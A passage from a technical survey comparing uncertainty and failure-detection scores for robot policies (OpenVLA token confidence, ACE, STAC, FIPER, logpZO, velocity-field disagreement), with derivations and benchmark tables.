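The loss is zero when the successful moment's confidence is at least 0.2 higher than the other moment's. If the confidences are 0.80 and 0.75, the gap is 0.15 too small, so the loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. Godwin trained small adapters, totaling 8.4 million parameters, on 11,378 such pairs of moments and left the original weights fixed. The policy keeps its ordinary action tokens and gains no token for abstaining.

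The test used 100 starting configurations, of which the original OpenVLA completed 58. Godwin averaged the confidence over all steps so far and calculated the AUROC after 130 and 260 steps, leaving out episodes that had already ended. The main results are the mean of the two values:

| Score | AUROC | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original OpenVLA, lowest of the seven top probabilities | 0.45 | 58% |
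| Linear probe on the original OpenVLA | 0.64 | 58% |
| Adapted OpenVLA, lowest of the seven top probabilities | 0.73 | 55% |
| Adapted OpenVLA, mean of the seven top probabilities | 0.74 | 55% |

The original token confidence ranked failures slightly worse than chance. With 58 successes and 42 failures, the AUROC of an uninformative score would often differ from 0.5 by about 0.06, so this result suggests that the score is uninformative rather than reliably reversed. This is consistent with the AUROC of 0.47 that Tang and colleagues found for mean entropy on the same suite.

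Training on outcomes clearly improved the score. Little of the gain comes from how the tokens are combined, because the AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.73 with the same method before and after. The drop in task success is less certain. The three training runs completed 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 configurations, and a difference this size could easily be due to chance. But a real drop is plausible, because a failed episode usually contains many correct movements, and the loss can lower their probability too. If another bin then becomes the most likely one, the robot takes a different action.

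A 4,097-parameter linear probe on the policy's activations avoids this risk because it leaves the policy unchanged. The adapted policy's AUROC was 0.096 higher than the probe's, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.011 to 0.202, so the test does not establish which is better.

The validation results make the comparison even less certain. On the 50 other configurations Godwin used to choose settings, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.70, the adapted policy 0.63, and the original token confidence about 0.56. The probe is the more cautious choice for someone with access to OpenVLA's activations, since it gives a comparable score without changing how the robot moves.

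## Which confidence scores does a diffusion or flow policy offer without changing its weights?

Diffusion and flow policies turn noise into continuous actions, so they have no token probabilities to use as confidence scores. Without changing the policy's weights, an engineer can instead compare several actions sampled for the same observation, compare one plan with the next, inspect the network's intermediate calculations, or use a separate network to measure how familiar the camera images are. The engineer can set thresholds for these scores using only successful episodes.

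### The likelihood of an action

The obvious counterpart of softmax response is the likelihood of the generated action. A continuous action has a probability density instead of a probability. For a flow policy, one can calculate it by following the path from the starting noise ε to the action A:

$$\log p(A) = \log p_0(\varepsilon) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(A^{\tau},\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here p₀ is the noise density and v is the velocity field. The divergence, div v, measures how fast neighboring points move apart. If the field squeezes a small interval of noise into an interval a tenth as wide, the density there rises tenfold.

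The integral takes a lot of computation because the divergence is a sum with one derivative for every number in the action chunk. A chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each needs 350 derivatives at every step along the path. Random estimates of the divergence need less computation but add noise. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe the same integral, applied to a robot's observations, as hard to estimate in high dimensions. The density is also hard to compute for diffusion policies because it depends on every sequence of intermediate denoising steps that could have produced the action, as Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*.

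Even an exact density would be an awkward confidence score because it depends on units. For example, 0.4 per centimeter is the same density as 0.04 per millimeter. Changing units adds the same constant to the logarithm of all of a policy's scores, so their ranking stays the same, but a threshold chosen for one robot is meaningless on another that scales its actions differently.

Density also depends on how tightly the demonstrated actions cluster, and this does change the ranking. Suppose that demonstrated positions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 millimeter when inserting a peg and 20 millimeters when moving through open space. A movement at the center of the open-space demonstrations has a density of 0.02 per millimeter. An insertion 2 millimeters off center gets a higher score, 0.054 per millimeter, even though it is farther from the center than 95% of the insertion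 demonstrations.

### The variance of repeated samples

The simplest substitute is to draw several chunks from different starting noise and measure how much they differ. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, do this with a modified π0. They average the standard deviation over the h actions that the robot is about to execute and over the set D of dimensions that move the gripper through space:

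$$U = \frac{1}{h\,|D|}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{d\in D}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(A^{(k)}_{j,d}-\bar A_{j,d}\right)^2}$$

K is the number of sampled chunks and Ā is their mean. The samples share one pass through the large vision-language model, so only the smaller action-generating part has to run K times.

When U is above a threshold, the system crops the relevant part of the image, encodes it at a higher resolution and plans again instead of abstaining. This happened at about 30% of decisions, and total computation was 1.4 to 1.6 times that of π0. Average success on LIBERO rose from 94.2% to 98.4%, but a version with only the changes to the image encoder reached 97.2%, so cropping and replanning added about one percentage point. The experiment did not measure whether U predicts failure.

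For abstention, variance is misleading when, as with the mug, there are two good routes.

### Action-chunk entropy

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue that valid alternatives in robot demonstrations are usually discrete, such as grasping from the side or from above. A confident policy should therefore produce a few tight clusters of actions, however far apart the clusters are. Their failure detector, FIPER, measures this clustering with action-chunk entropy (ACE).

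To compute ACE, FIPER samples a batch of chunks and converts them into future gripper positions. For each future step i, it divides space into cells and counts the share p of samples in each cell c. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in the calibration episodes. The score adds up the entropies of the H steps in the chunk:

$$\text{ACE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{c} p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}$$

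Treating the steps separately loses information about how they depend on each other, but a histogram of whole chunks would need far more samples than a robot has time to draw. The following example uses 32 samples of one position in a histogram with cells 1 centimeter wide.

| Sampled positions | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All in one cell | under 1 cm | 0 bits |
| 16 on each side of the mug, 20 cm apart | 10 cm | 1 bit |
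| Spread evenly over eight neighboring cells | 2.3 cm | 3 bits |

Variance ranks the two clean routes as least certain, while entropy ranks the smear across eight cells that way. But entropy still rises with the number of valid options. If a robot can stack three blocks in six equally good orders, the choice of order alone can contribute 2.6 bits, nearly as much as the smear. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that varied demonstrations can raise ACE in successful episodes. The threshold must then be higher, so the detector misses more failures.

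### Comparing successive plans

When a policy predicts 16 actions and executes eight before planning again, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same time steps as the first eight of the new one. Agia and colleagues compare these overlapping actions and call the comparison STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency.

They reason that a plan contains an implicit forecast of how the scene will develop. The new plan should resemble the rest of the old one if the robot's movements have the expected effects, but the two are likely to diverge if the gripper misses the object or the box slides away.

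Two single chunks could differ just because of random sampling, so STAC compares batches. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\beta}\right)$$

Samples a and a′ come from the old plan, b and b′ come from the new one, and β determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose two samples have a similarity of 1 if they take the same route around the mug and 0 otherwise.

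| Old plan | New plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 2 |

The distance does not rise while the policy stays evenly split between good routes, and it rises most when the policy suddenly reverses. But it also rises when the policy settles on one of two good routes, which happens in successful episodes too. Römer and colleagues criticize STAC for this.

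STAC keeps a running total of the distances over the episode and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a high percentile of the totals from successful calibration episodes (the 95th in the experiments). The total can reveal slight but constant jitter. It also grows with time, so a failed episode can cross the threshold simply by lasting longer than a successful one.

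STAC cannot detect a policy that confidently carries out the wrong plan, because such a policy is consistent. Agia and colleagues therefore combine STAC, in a system called Sentinel, with a vision-language model that uses video of the robot to check whether the task is progressing.

### The denoising loss on the policy's own actions

A diffusion policy learns by adding known noise to demonstrated actions and predicting that noise. One can repeat the exercise after training, using an action A that the policy has just generated:

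$$S = \mathbb{E}_{i,\varepsilon}\left\|\,\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,A + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\varepsilon,\; o,\; i\right)\right\|^2$$

Here o is the observation, i is the noise level, ᾱ determines how much of the action remains at that level, and ε_θ is the network's noise prediction. Agia and colleagues average the error over 256 generated chunks and ten noise levels. A related score removes the added noise and measures how far the reconstructed action is from the original. This takes much more computation because each reconstruction repeats part of the denoising process.

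In familiar scenes, the error should be about as low as it was in training. In unfamiliar ones, the network's predictions at different noise levels may be inconsistent with each other, which can raise the error. Some error is unavoidable even in familiar scenes. With enough noise, an action could have come from either route around the mug, and no network can tell exactly which noise was added. The score therefore partly reflects a choice between valid actions. Römer and colleagues note that a published failure detector based on this loss does not transfer directly to flow matching.

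### The spread of the flow field

Another score separates the choice of route from the uncertainty along it. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, look at a partly formed chunk and estimate how much the final chunk could still vary. They use a known identity for flow matching:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A \mid A^{\tau}) = \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau}\left[I + (1-\tau)J\right]$$

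I is the identity matrix, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity field with respect to the partly formed chunk. The uncertainty score is the sum of the variances on the diagonal, and it can also be split into one score per action.

When the action is a single number and the flow time τ is 0.9, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.011. If all neighboring points flow to the same final action, the derivative is −10, so the bracket and the variance are both zero. If they converge less strongly, with a derivative of −5, the variance is 0.0056, a standard deviation of about 0.075.

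By τ = 0.9, a chunk that has flowed toward the left of the mug can hardly end up on the right, so the other route adds almost nothing to the score. The total variance of a policy's actions is the average local variance plus the variance between the destinations of different paths. The flow-field score measures only the local variance, while ordinary sampling measures both parts. Computing the flow-field score takes one chunk and 40 random probes of the derivatives, with no retraining.

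Ben-Ami and colleagues use the score to decide how many actions the robot executes before taking a new observation. They compute the average uncertainty of the first action, the first two, the first three and so on, and the robot stops just before the largest increase in that average. If five actions have uncertainties of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the averages are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2.6, so the robot executes three. A minimum length prevents very short chunks.

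They tested this on π0.5, a successor of π0, with LIBERO objects moved progressively farther from their usual positions. Their method succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 48.7% for an older method that measures the entropy of 20 sampled chunks and 47.2% for always executing ten actions. The half-point lead over the entropy method could be chance, but their method was clearly faster, with a computing time of 204 milliseconds per decision compared with 583. Running the policy with no uncertainty estimate took 68 milliseconds.

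The best evidence that the score ignores harmless choices comes from a task with two moka pots, which the robot can put on the stove in either order. Both methods succeeded 75% of the time, but the flow-field method needed 49 decisions per episode and the entropy method 58. Across tasks, however, the two scores had a correlation of 0.88 for whole chunks.

The flow-field score also rose steadily as the objects moved farther away and the success rate with a fixed horizon fell from 99.6% to 10.2%. This makes it a plausible failure signal, but Ben-Ami and colleagues did not test it as one, so its AUROC for individual episodes is unknown.

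### Choice or ignorance?

The mug example shows how these scores differ for a policy with two good routes, and what they have in common when a policy has memorized one route and someone moves the mug into it.

| Score | Even choice between two good routes | Memorized route that now hits the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of samples | High | Low |
| ACE | Moderate | Low |
| STAC | Rises when the policy settles on a route | Low until the plan changes |
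| Denoising loss | Raised at high noise levels | Can be low |
| Flow-field spread at τ = 0.9 | Low | Low |

All five scores describe the distribution of actions that one network has learned, so none of them directly measures epistemic uncertainty. A network can learn a narrow distribution that is wrong for the current scene. Agia and colleagues say that the variance of a policy's outputs does not measure epistemic uncertainty, and that measuring it would require training several policies. The scores can detect it only when an unfamiliar scene happens to make the network's actions scatter or change from one plan to the next.

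### Scores that look only at the input

A more direct approach is to ask whether the robot has seen anything like the current scene. Random network distillation does this with two networks. The target network g has random weights that never change, and the predictor f learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful episodes. The score is the remaining error:

$$s(o) = \|f(o) - g(o)\|$$

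The outputs of g have no meaning, but f can only match them on inputs similar to those it trained on. In FIPER, both networks take the policy's own encoding of the camera images as input. This encoding omits many details that don't affect the robot's actions, and using it worked much better than using the raw images.

FAIL-Detect, the system by Xu and colleagues, introduced a score called logpZO. It trains a separate flow network f that leads from observations O to random noise, the reverse of the usual direction. For a new observation, it takes one step and measures the squared length of the result:

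$$Z = O + f(O, 0), \qquad s(O) = \|Z\|^2$$

Xu and colleagues interpret this as a likelihood. A familiar observation should lead to typical noise, and longer noise vectors have lower density. They avoid the divergence integral by calculating the density of the noise rather than of the observation.

That interpretation fits a full path better than a single step. If training pairs observations and noise at random, the best single-step prediction for any familiar observation is −O, because the average noise is zero. Z is then close to zero, and it becomes large only where the network fails to predict −O. logpZO therefore works much like random network distillation, since both measure a network's error on a task it learned from familiar inputs.

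These scores come closest to measuring ignorance, but they do not measure whether the policy can handle an unfamiliar scene. A new tablecloth may change the images without affecting the grasp, and a slightly larger box may need the same movements. The policy can also fail in familiar scenes if the task is hard. In a simulated block-stacking task from FIPER, the policy failed in 40% of episodes with ordinary blocks and succeeded in 36% of those with altered blocks or targets. A detector that flagged every altered scene and no others would predict failure on that task with a balanced accuracy of only about 59%.

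### Tests of STAC

Agia and colleagues tested diffusion policies on three simulated tasks and one real one. They set the thresholds using 50 successful episodes per simulated task and ten on the real robot. In the simulated Close Box task, two mobile robots have 24 seconds to fold in a box's three lids. The policy succeeded in 91% of episodes with ordinary boxes, but in only 41% when the box sizes went beyond those in the demonstrations. The table's last column covers only the successful episodes with altered boxes.

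| Score | Failures flagged | Successes left unflagged | Successes with altered boxes left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of samples | 26% | 96% | 100% |
| Denoising loss | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| STAC | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| Distance from familiar observations | 94% | 70% | 0% |

The score in the last row uses the policy's own encoding of what the robot observes. It raised a false alarm in every successful episode with an altered box, and so did the same score with two other image encoders. STAC and the denoising loss avoided most of these false alarms because they respond to the policy's behavior.

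In the box-closing task, the denoising loss did about as well as STAC, perhaps because the robots had few alternative ways to close the box. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position and can approach it from many sides, only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90%. The distance from familiar observations, which is an input score, also did well on this task.

STAC's alarms came after an average of 14.7 seconds with altered boxes and 7.2 seconds with ordinary ones. Agia and colleagues say the aim is to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

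STAC did much worse when policies failed consistently, for example by dropping a cloth before it reached the object it was supposed to cover. It flagged only 44% of such failures in Close Box and the cloth task. Sentinel, which raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model does, flagged 93%, and its false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher.

On the real robot, which had to push a chair under a table, STAC flagged eight of ten failures and one of ten successes. The variance of samples flagged six failures and one success. The vision-language model flagged nine failures and no successes, but its alarms came about three seconds later than STAC's.

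### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. They tested both flow and diffusion policies, and in some episodes they raised the camera by 10 centimeters partway through. They left STAC out of the two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill, because it was too slow.

Flow policies were compared in simulation on four tasks, with and without the camera shift, using two measures of accuracy, which gave 16 comparisons. logpZO was among the best three scores in 11 of them, random network distillation in ten and STAC in nine. This version of random network distillation took the planned actions as input as well as the observation. logpZO ranked first most often, and STAC ranked first in four comparisons.

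One of the two measures favors sensitive detectors. It uses the policy's success rate to weight the share of failures flagged, and its failure rate to weight the share of successes left unflagged. On a task of moving a can between bins, where the policy succeeded 98% of the time, a detector that always raised an alarm would get 98%. Balanced accuracy is more useful. On that measure, the best confidence score for each task averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Different scores were best on different tasks, so no single one can be expected to do that well on all of them.

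The largest practical difference was speed. STAC drew 256 chunks and took 1.45 seconds per decision, while logpZO took 0.04 seconds or less. STAC also raised its alarms late. With the square nut, its alarms came after 352 steps on average, though successful episodes lasted an average of only 151.

Much of this delay came from the threshold. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's fixed threshold with one that varied over the episode, the average alarm came after 119 steps, and their weighted accuracy measure rose from 38% to 76%. But with the can and the shifted camera, the same change lowered weighted accuracy from 26% to 5%.

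FAIL-Detect and STAC set their thresholds by the conformal method, which limits false alarms only for episodes similar to the calibration ones. On the real robots, thresholds calibrated on ordinary scenes sometimes led to false alarms in nearly every successful episode with a crumpled or differently colored towel. Calibrating on successful episodes from the altered scenes helped, but an engineer would have to collect these episodes for each new setting.

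### FIPER and the combination of input and action scores

FIPER raises an alarm only if the random network distillation and ACE scores both exceed their thresholds. It sums each score over a window of recent decisions, because single readings caused many false alarms. The idea is that an unfamiliar scene matters only if the policy's actions also become uncertain, and that uncertain actions in a familiar scene may only mean the policy has several options to choose from.

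Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks. Flow policies sorted and stacked blocks in simulation. Diffusion policies did the simulated PushT task and, on real robots, folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. The calibration sets contained 50 successes for each simulated task and ten for each real one. These are the averages over the five tasks, with alarm times as a share of the longest allowed episode:

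| Score | Failures flagged | Successes left unflagged | Balanced accuracy | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 55% | 84% | 69% | 35% |
| STAC | 52% | 83% | 68% | 42% |
| Random network distillation | 89% | 45% | 67% | 18% |
| ACE | 92% | 56% | 74% | 25% |
| FIPER (both of the above) | 92% | 65% | 78% | 30% |

ACE did better than STAC partly because several tasks allow many valid sequences of movements. On the sorting task, STAC flagged only 9% of failures. But FIPER did worse than a simpler score on the stacking task, where the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar observations had a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with FIPER's 73%.

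Combining the two scores helped almost only on the real robots. In the three simulated tasks, which had 300 to 800 test episodes each, FIPER's balanced accuracy was within one percentage point of ACE's. On the real robots, using FIPER instead of ACE alone raised balanced accuracy from 82% to 85% for the pretzel task and from 80% to 96% for the chair task. In the chair task, the share of successful episodes that were not flagged rose from 60% to 93%. These two tasks had only 20 test episodes each, so the average gain of four points across the five tasks depends on few episodes.

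For every method, Römer and colleagues used the window length and type of threshold that worked best across the five test environments, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. FIPER also had an extra window length to adjust, and the threshold that worked best for it does not guarantee a limit on false alarms.

Raising an alarm when either ACE or random network distillation gave a high score flagged 93% of failures but also 57% of successes, even with the threshold type that suited this rule best. Sentinel lost much less by applying the same rule to its two detectors, because they catch different failures and each rarely raises a false alarm. Random network distillation raises too many false alarms for this rule, so it is more useful as a second condition that an ACE alarm has to meet.

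## Does disagreement within an ensemble carry over to generated actions?

A policy that has memorized a route around a mug may confidently repeat it after someone moves the mug into its path. A second policy trained on the same demonstrations might act differently in that situation, just as members of a deep ensemble often disagree on unfamiliar inputs. An engineer can measure disagreement between classifiers by comparing their class probabilities, but flow policies don't output class probabilities, so they need a different measure.

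### Why comparing final actions is misleading

The obvious measure of disagreement, the average distance between actions sampled from each policy, can be larger for identical policies than for different ones. For example, two identical policies might each pass the mug 10 centimeters to its left or right with equal probability. Half the time, their samples land on opposite sides, 20 centimeters apart, so the average distance is 10 centimeters. If two different policies each always take a single route, and the routes are 5 centimeters apart, the average is half that distance.

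Römer and colleagues include this score as a baseline called Action-L2 in their 2026 work on flow-based policies. It is the mean distance between the chunks sampled from one policy and those sampled from another, each with its own starting noise.

Using the same starting noise for both policies helps, since identical networks then produce identical actions. But a small difference between networks can still produce a large distance between their actions. Suppose one policy goes left for 50% of noise samples and the other for 46%. If the action is a single number, a flow preserves the order of the noise samples, so the policies go to opposite sides for 4% of them. If the actions are 20 centimeters apart on those samples and nearly the same on the rest, the root-mean-square distance is about 4 centimeters.

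### Velocity-field disagreement

Römer and colleagues compare the policies while the action is still forming. One policy starts from random noise and follows its own velocity field throughout. At each step, the other policy computes its velocity for the same partly formed action. The score, which Römer and colleagues call velocity-field disagreement (VFD), is the sum of the squared differences between the two velocities over all steps.

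Whether the partly formed action is already heading left or right of the mug, an identical policy computes the same velocity at that point, so the difference between the two velocities is zero. Having two routes therefore doesn't raise the score, as long as both policies have learned the same two.

The squared differences also need weights, which come from a derivation that starts with mutual information. Here, mutual information measures how much an action would reveal about which member of the ensemble generated it. For M members with action distributions p₁ to p_M, it is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each member and the mixture of all of them:

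$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j$$

Measuring disagreement within an ensemble treats its members as a sample of the many networks that fit the training data. If all members are identical, the measured disagreement is zero, no matter how many different routes each can generate.

The mixture is hard to work with because its velocity field depends on the members' densities. But KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from a mixture is never larger than the average divergence from its components. This gives an upper bound that involves only pairs of members:

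$$I \le \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

The bound can be loose. With two ensemble members, the mutual information never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, because an action can at most identify which member produced it, but the pairwise divergence has no upper limit. An engineer can use the divergence to rank scenes by disagreement but shouldn't read it as an amount of information.

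Calculating a KL divergence normally requires the density of each action, which takes too much computation for a flow policy. Römer and colleagues prove an identity that needs only the velocities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)=\int_0^1 \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\;\mathbb{E}\left\|v_1(A^\tau,\tau)-v_2(A^\tau,\tau)\right\|^2 d\tau$$

As before, τ is the flow time, and the average is over partly formed actions on the first policy's paths.

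The proof follows the divergence from pure noise to the finished action. Both policies start from the same noise distribution, so the divergence is zero at τ = 0. After that, it changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v_1-v_2)\cdot(\nabla\log p_1^\tau-\nabla\log p_2^\tau)\right]$$

where ∇log p points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. In flow matching, the velocity determines this direction:

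$$\nabla\log p^\tau(x)=\frac{\tau\,v(x,\tau)-x}{1-\tau}$$

Subtracting the second policy's expression from the first's cancels x and leaves (v₁ − v₂)·τ/(1 − τ). The rate of change is therefore the squared velocity difference multiplied by τ/(1 − τ), and integrating it from τ = 0 to τ = 1 gives the identity. The identity is exact for ideal velocity fields that meet some smoothness conditions and approximate for trained networks.

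### Checking the identity on two normal distributions

Suppose each policy outputs a single number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two means differ by D. At every point, the velocities then differ by

$$v_1-v_2=\pm\frac{D(1-\tau)}{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}$$

Squaring this and multiplying by the weight gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}=D^2\int_0^1\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{\left(\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2\right)^2}\,d\tau = D^2\left[\frac{2\tau-1}{4\left(\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2\right)}\right]_0^1=\frac{D^2}{2}$$

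which is the known KL divergence between these distributions. A computer has to replace the integral with a sum. With ten equal steps, the sum is 0.498D², so the approximation is very good in this case. The weight grows without limit as τ approaches 1, but the last of the ten steps is at τ = 0.9, where the weight is 9.

If both distributions have a standard deviation of σ instead, the divergence is D²/(2σ²), so the same difference gives a larger divergence when the task requires precision. If two policies differ by 2 millimeters when inserting a peg, and each has a standard deviation of 1 millimeter, the divergence is 2. If they differ by the same amount when moving through open space, with a standard deviation of 20 millimeters, it is only 0.005. Action-L2 would score the open-space movement higher, because two samples of it are about 23 millimeters apart on average even if the policies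 are identical.

The full score averages over all pairs of different members and N steps:

$$\text{VFD}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{\tau_\ell}{1-\tau_\ell}\left\|v_i(A_i^{\tau_\ell},\tau_\ell)-v_j(A_i^{\tau_\ell},\tau_\ell)\right\|^2$$

A_i is the action that member i is forming, and the score is also averaged over several noise samples.

Römer and colleagues tested VFD on a toy problem in which every input has two groups of valid outputs, like the two routes around the mug. They trained five small networks on inputs from a ring-shaped region. VFD was low on the ring and high far from it, and its pattern closely resembled that of the actual divergence between the networks and the true distribution.

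### GU and DECU

Two older ensemble scores come from work on diffusion models. Generative uncertainty (GU) gives every member the same starting noise and treats the resulting actions as samples from a normal distribution. Römer and colleagues use a version for robots that sums the log variances of all the numbers in the action chunk.

Two good routes can inflate these variances, for the reason described above. Adding logarithms also lets close agreement on one number cancel a large disagreement on another. If two members differ by 0.1 on each of two numbers, GU gives almost exactly the same score as if they differed by 1 on one number and 0.01 on the other, even though the total squared difference is 50 times larger in the second case.

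Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, introduced DECU for image generators. One member removes noise up to a branching point, and all members then take the next step from the same partly formed image. DECU therefore avoids comparing samples that took different routes, as VFD does, but it looks at only one moment. It converts the squared distances D_ij between the members' outputs into an estimate of mutual information, using a formula from *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* (2023):

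$$\text{DECU}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-D_{ij}}\right)$$

On ImageNet, the average score was higher for classes with few training images, as it should be for a measure of epistemic uncertainty. But the score cannot exceed ln M, and Berry and colleagues found that it approached this limit when they measured it too long after the branching point.

The limit is a more serious problem for robots because action chunks contain many numbers. A chunk of 50 seven-dimensional actions has 350. If two members' velocities differ by 0.2 on each number, the squared distance is 14, and if they differ by 0.4, it is 56. DECU is 0.69315 in both cases, so it barely distinguishes a moderate disagreement from one twice as large.

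### Does VFD rise on tasks that the policy fails?

Römer and colleagues tested a two-member ensemble of each of three policies. SmolVLA and X-VLA are VLAs, while FastWAM is a world-action model, which also learns to predict future camera images. The initial training data covered only three of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, along with 30 tasks from other LIBERO suites. In each of 15 rounds, they added five randomly chosen LIBERO-Long demonstrations and trained the policies further.

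In each round, they computed each task's average uncertainty from its starting scenes and compared it with the policy's success rate on that task. The table shows the rank correlations with the sign reversed, so 1 would mean that success always falls as uncertainty rises.

| Policy | Parameters | VFD | GU | Action-L2 | DECU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 550 million | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
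| X-VLA | 900 million | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| FastWAM | 6 billion | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

VFD was best for every policy, but its correlation was lowest for the largest policy. FastWAM's result also varied considerably across the three training runs (standard deviation 0.17).

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, repeated the SmolVLA experiment with newly trained ensembles of two. They found the same ranking, with correlations of 0.75 for VFD, 0.66 for GU, 0.56 for Action-L2 and 0.37 for DECU. But counting how many demonstrations of each task the policy had trained on gave 0.82. At the start, seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations, and the policy almost always failed them. A score can therefore do well on this test just by separating tasks with demonstrations from tasks without them.

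This is still useful, because a robot in a new home has no list of the tasks and scenes its training covered. However, a robot also has to decide which attempts at a familiar task to decline, and VFD was only slightly better than chance at separating failures from successes within a task. After ten rounds, its AUROC for this was 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.60. This was partly because the same policy often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another from the same starting position. These differences accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes, and no score computed before the robot moves could predict them.

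If VFD measures missing data, new demonstrations should help most where it is high. Römer and colleagues tested this by using VFD to choose both the tasks and the starting positions for new demonstrations. After 15 rounds, SmolVLA succeeded in 67.1% of episodes with VFD, 64.0% with GU and 54.6% with random choices. When Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment, it succeeded in 61.9% with VFD, 64.4% with GU and 54.7% with random choices. Both ensemble scores led to higher success rates than random choices in both studies, but VFD's advantage over GU did not replicate.

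### Can VFD detect failures during an episode?

Römer and colleagues also computed VFD each time the robot planned a new chunk. They tested it on PushT, on altered LIBERO-Long scenes from LIBERO-Plus, and on a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. They set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the highest scores from successful calibration episodes. The table shows balanced accuracy for VFD and three scores that need no second policy.

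| Score | PushT | LIBERO-Plus | Real robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 64% | 79% | 73% | 72% |
| logpZO | 53% | 68% | 70% | 64% |
| ACE | 55% | 75% | 54% | 61% |
| STAC | 55% | 70% | 43% | 56% |

VFD averaged 8 percentage points higher than logpZO, the best baseline, which measures how familiar the camera images are. On LIBERO-Plus, VFD flagged 92% of failures and left 66% of successes unflagged, while logpZO flagged 99% and left only 37% unflagged. Fewer false alarms are the expected advantage of comparing actions, since two policies can agree about what to do in a scene that looks unfamiliar.

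The real-robot results are less clear. VFD flagged 60% of failures and left 87% of successes unflagged, while logpZO flagged 90% of failures and left 49% of successes unflagged. VFD's alarms also came later, after an average of 51% of the longest episode's duration, compared with 14% for logpZO. LogpZO might therefore suit a robot that has to stop before it drops something, despite the false alarms.

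The results also differed by task. When the robot had to put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it, VFD flagged only 30% of failures, and its balanced accuracy was 60%, compared with 71% for logpZO. On the two tasks with bowls, VFD reached 78% and 81%.

### What a second policy costs

Running two policies can take less than twice as long as running one. During an episode, Römer and colleagues follow only the acting policy's path, which that policy has to compute anyway to produce an action. The second policy takes about 25 milliseconds for one pass through its vision-language model and about 14 milliseconds for each flow time at which it computes a velocity. With four flow times, that adds up to about 81 milliseconds, close to the measured 89.

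They measured these results for SmolVLA on the real-robot episodes. Without VFD, the policy takes 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk.

| Ensemble size | Flow times compared | Chunks sampled | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms | 2.48× |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms | 1.29× |
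| 2 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms | 1.19× |

Comparing the velocities once works almost as well as comparing them four times, provided that the comparison happens late in generation. Disagreement was more informative when the partly formed action contained less noise, and a single comparison at flow time τ = 0.8 worked well. The fastest version increases planning time by less than a fifth.

Increasing the ensemble from two to four members raised balanced accuracy by 5 percentage points but added another 162 milliseconds. The test had only 67 failures and 85 successes, so a difference of this size could be partly due to chance. In the LIBERO-Long experiment, ensemble size had little effect on the correlation between VFD and success.

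The table leaves out memory and training, which may be the larger burdens. Engineers have to retrain the second policy whenever they retrain the first. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one SmolVLA policy for such an ensemble took 6.5 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU. Keller and colleagues found that scores based on one policy's internal features could match an ensemble of two, which makes the second policy harder to justify.

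### Are the members independent enough?

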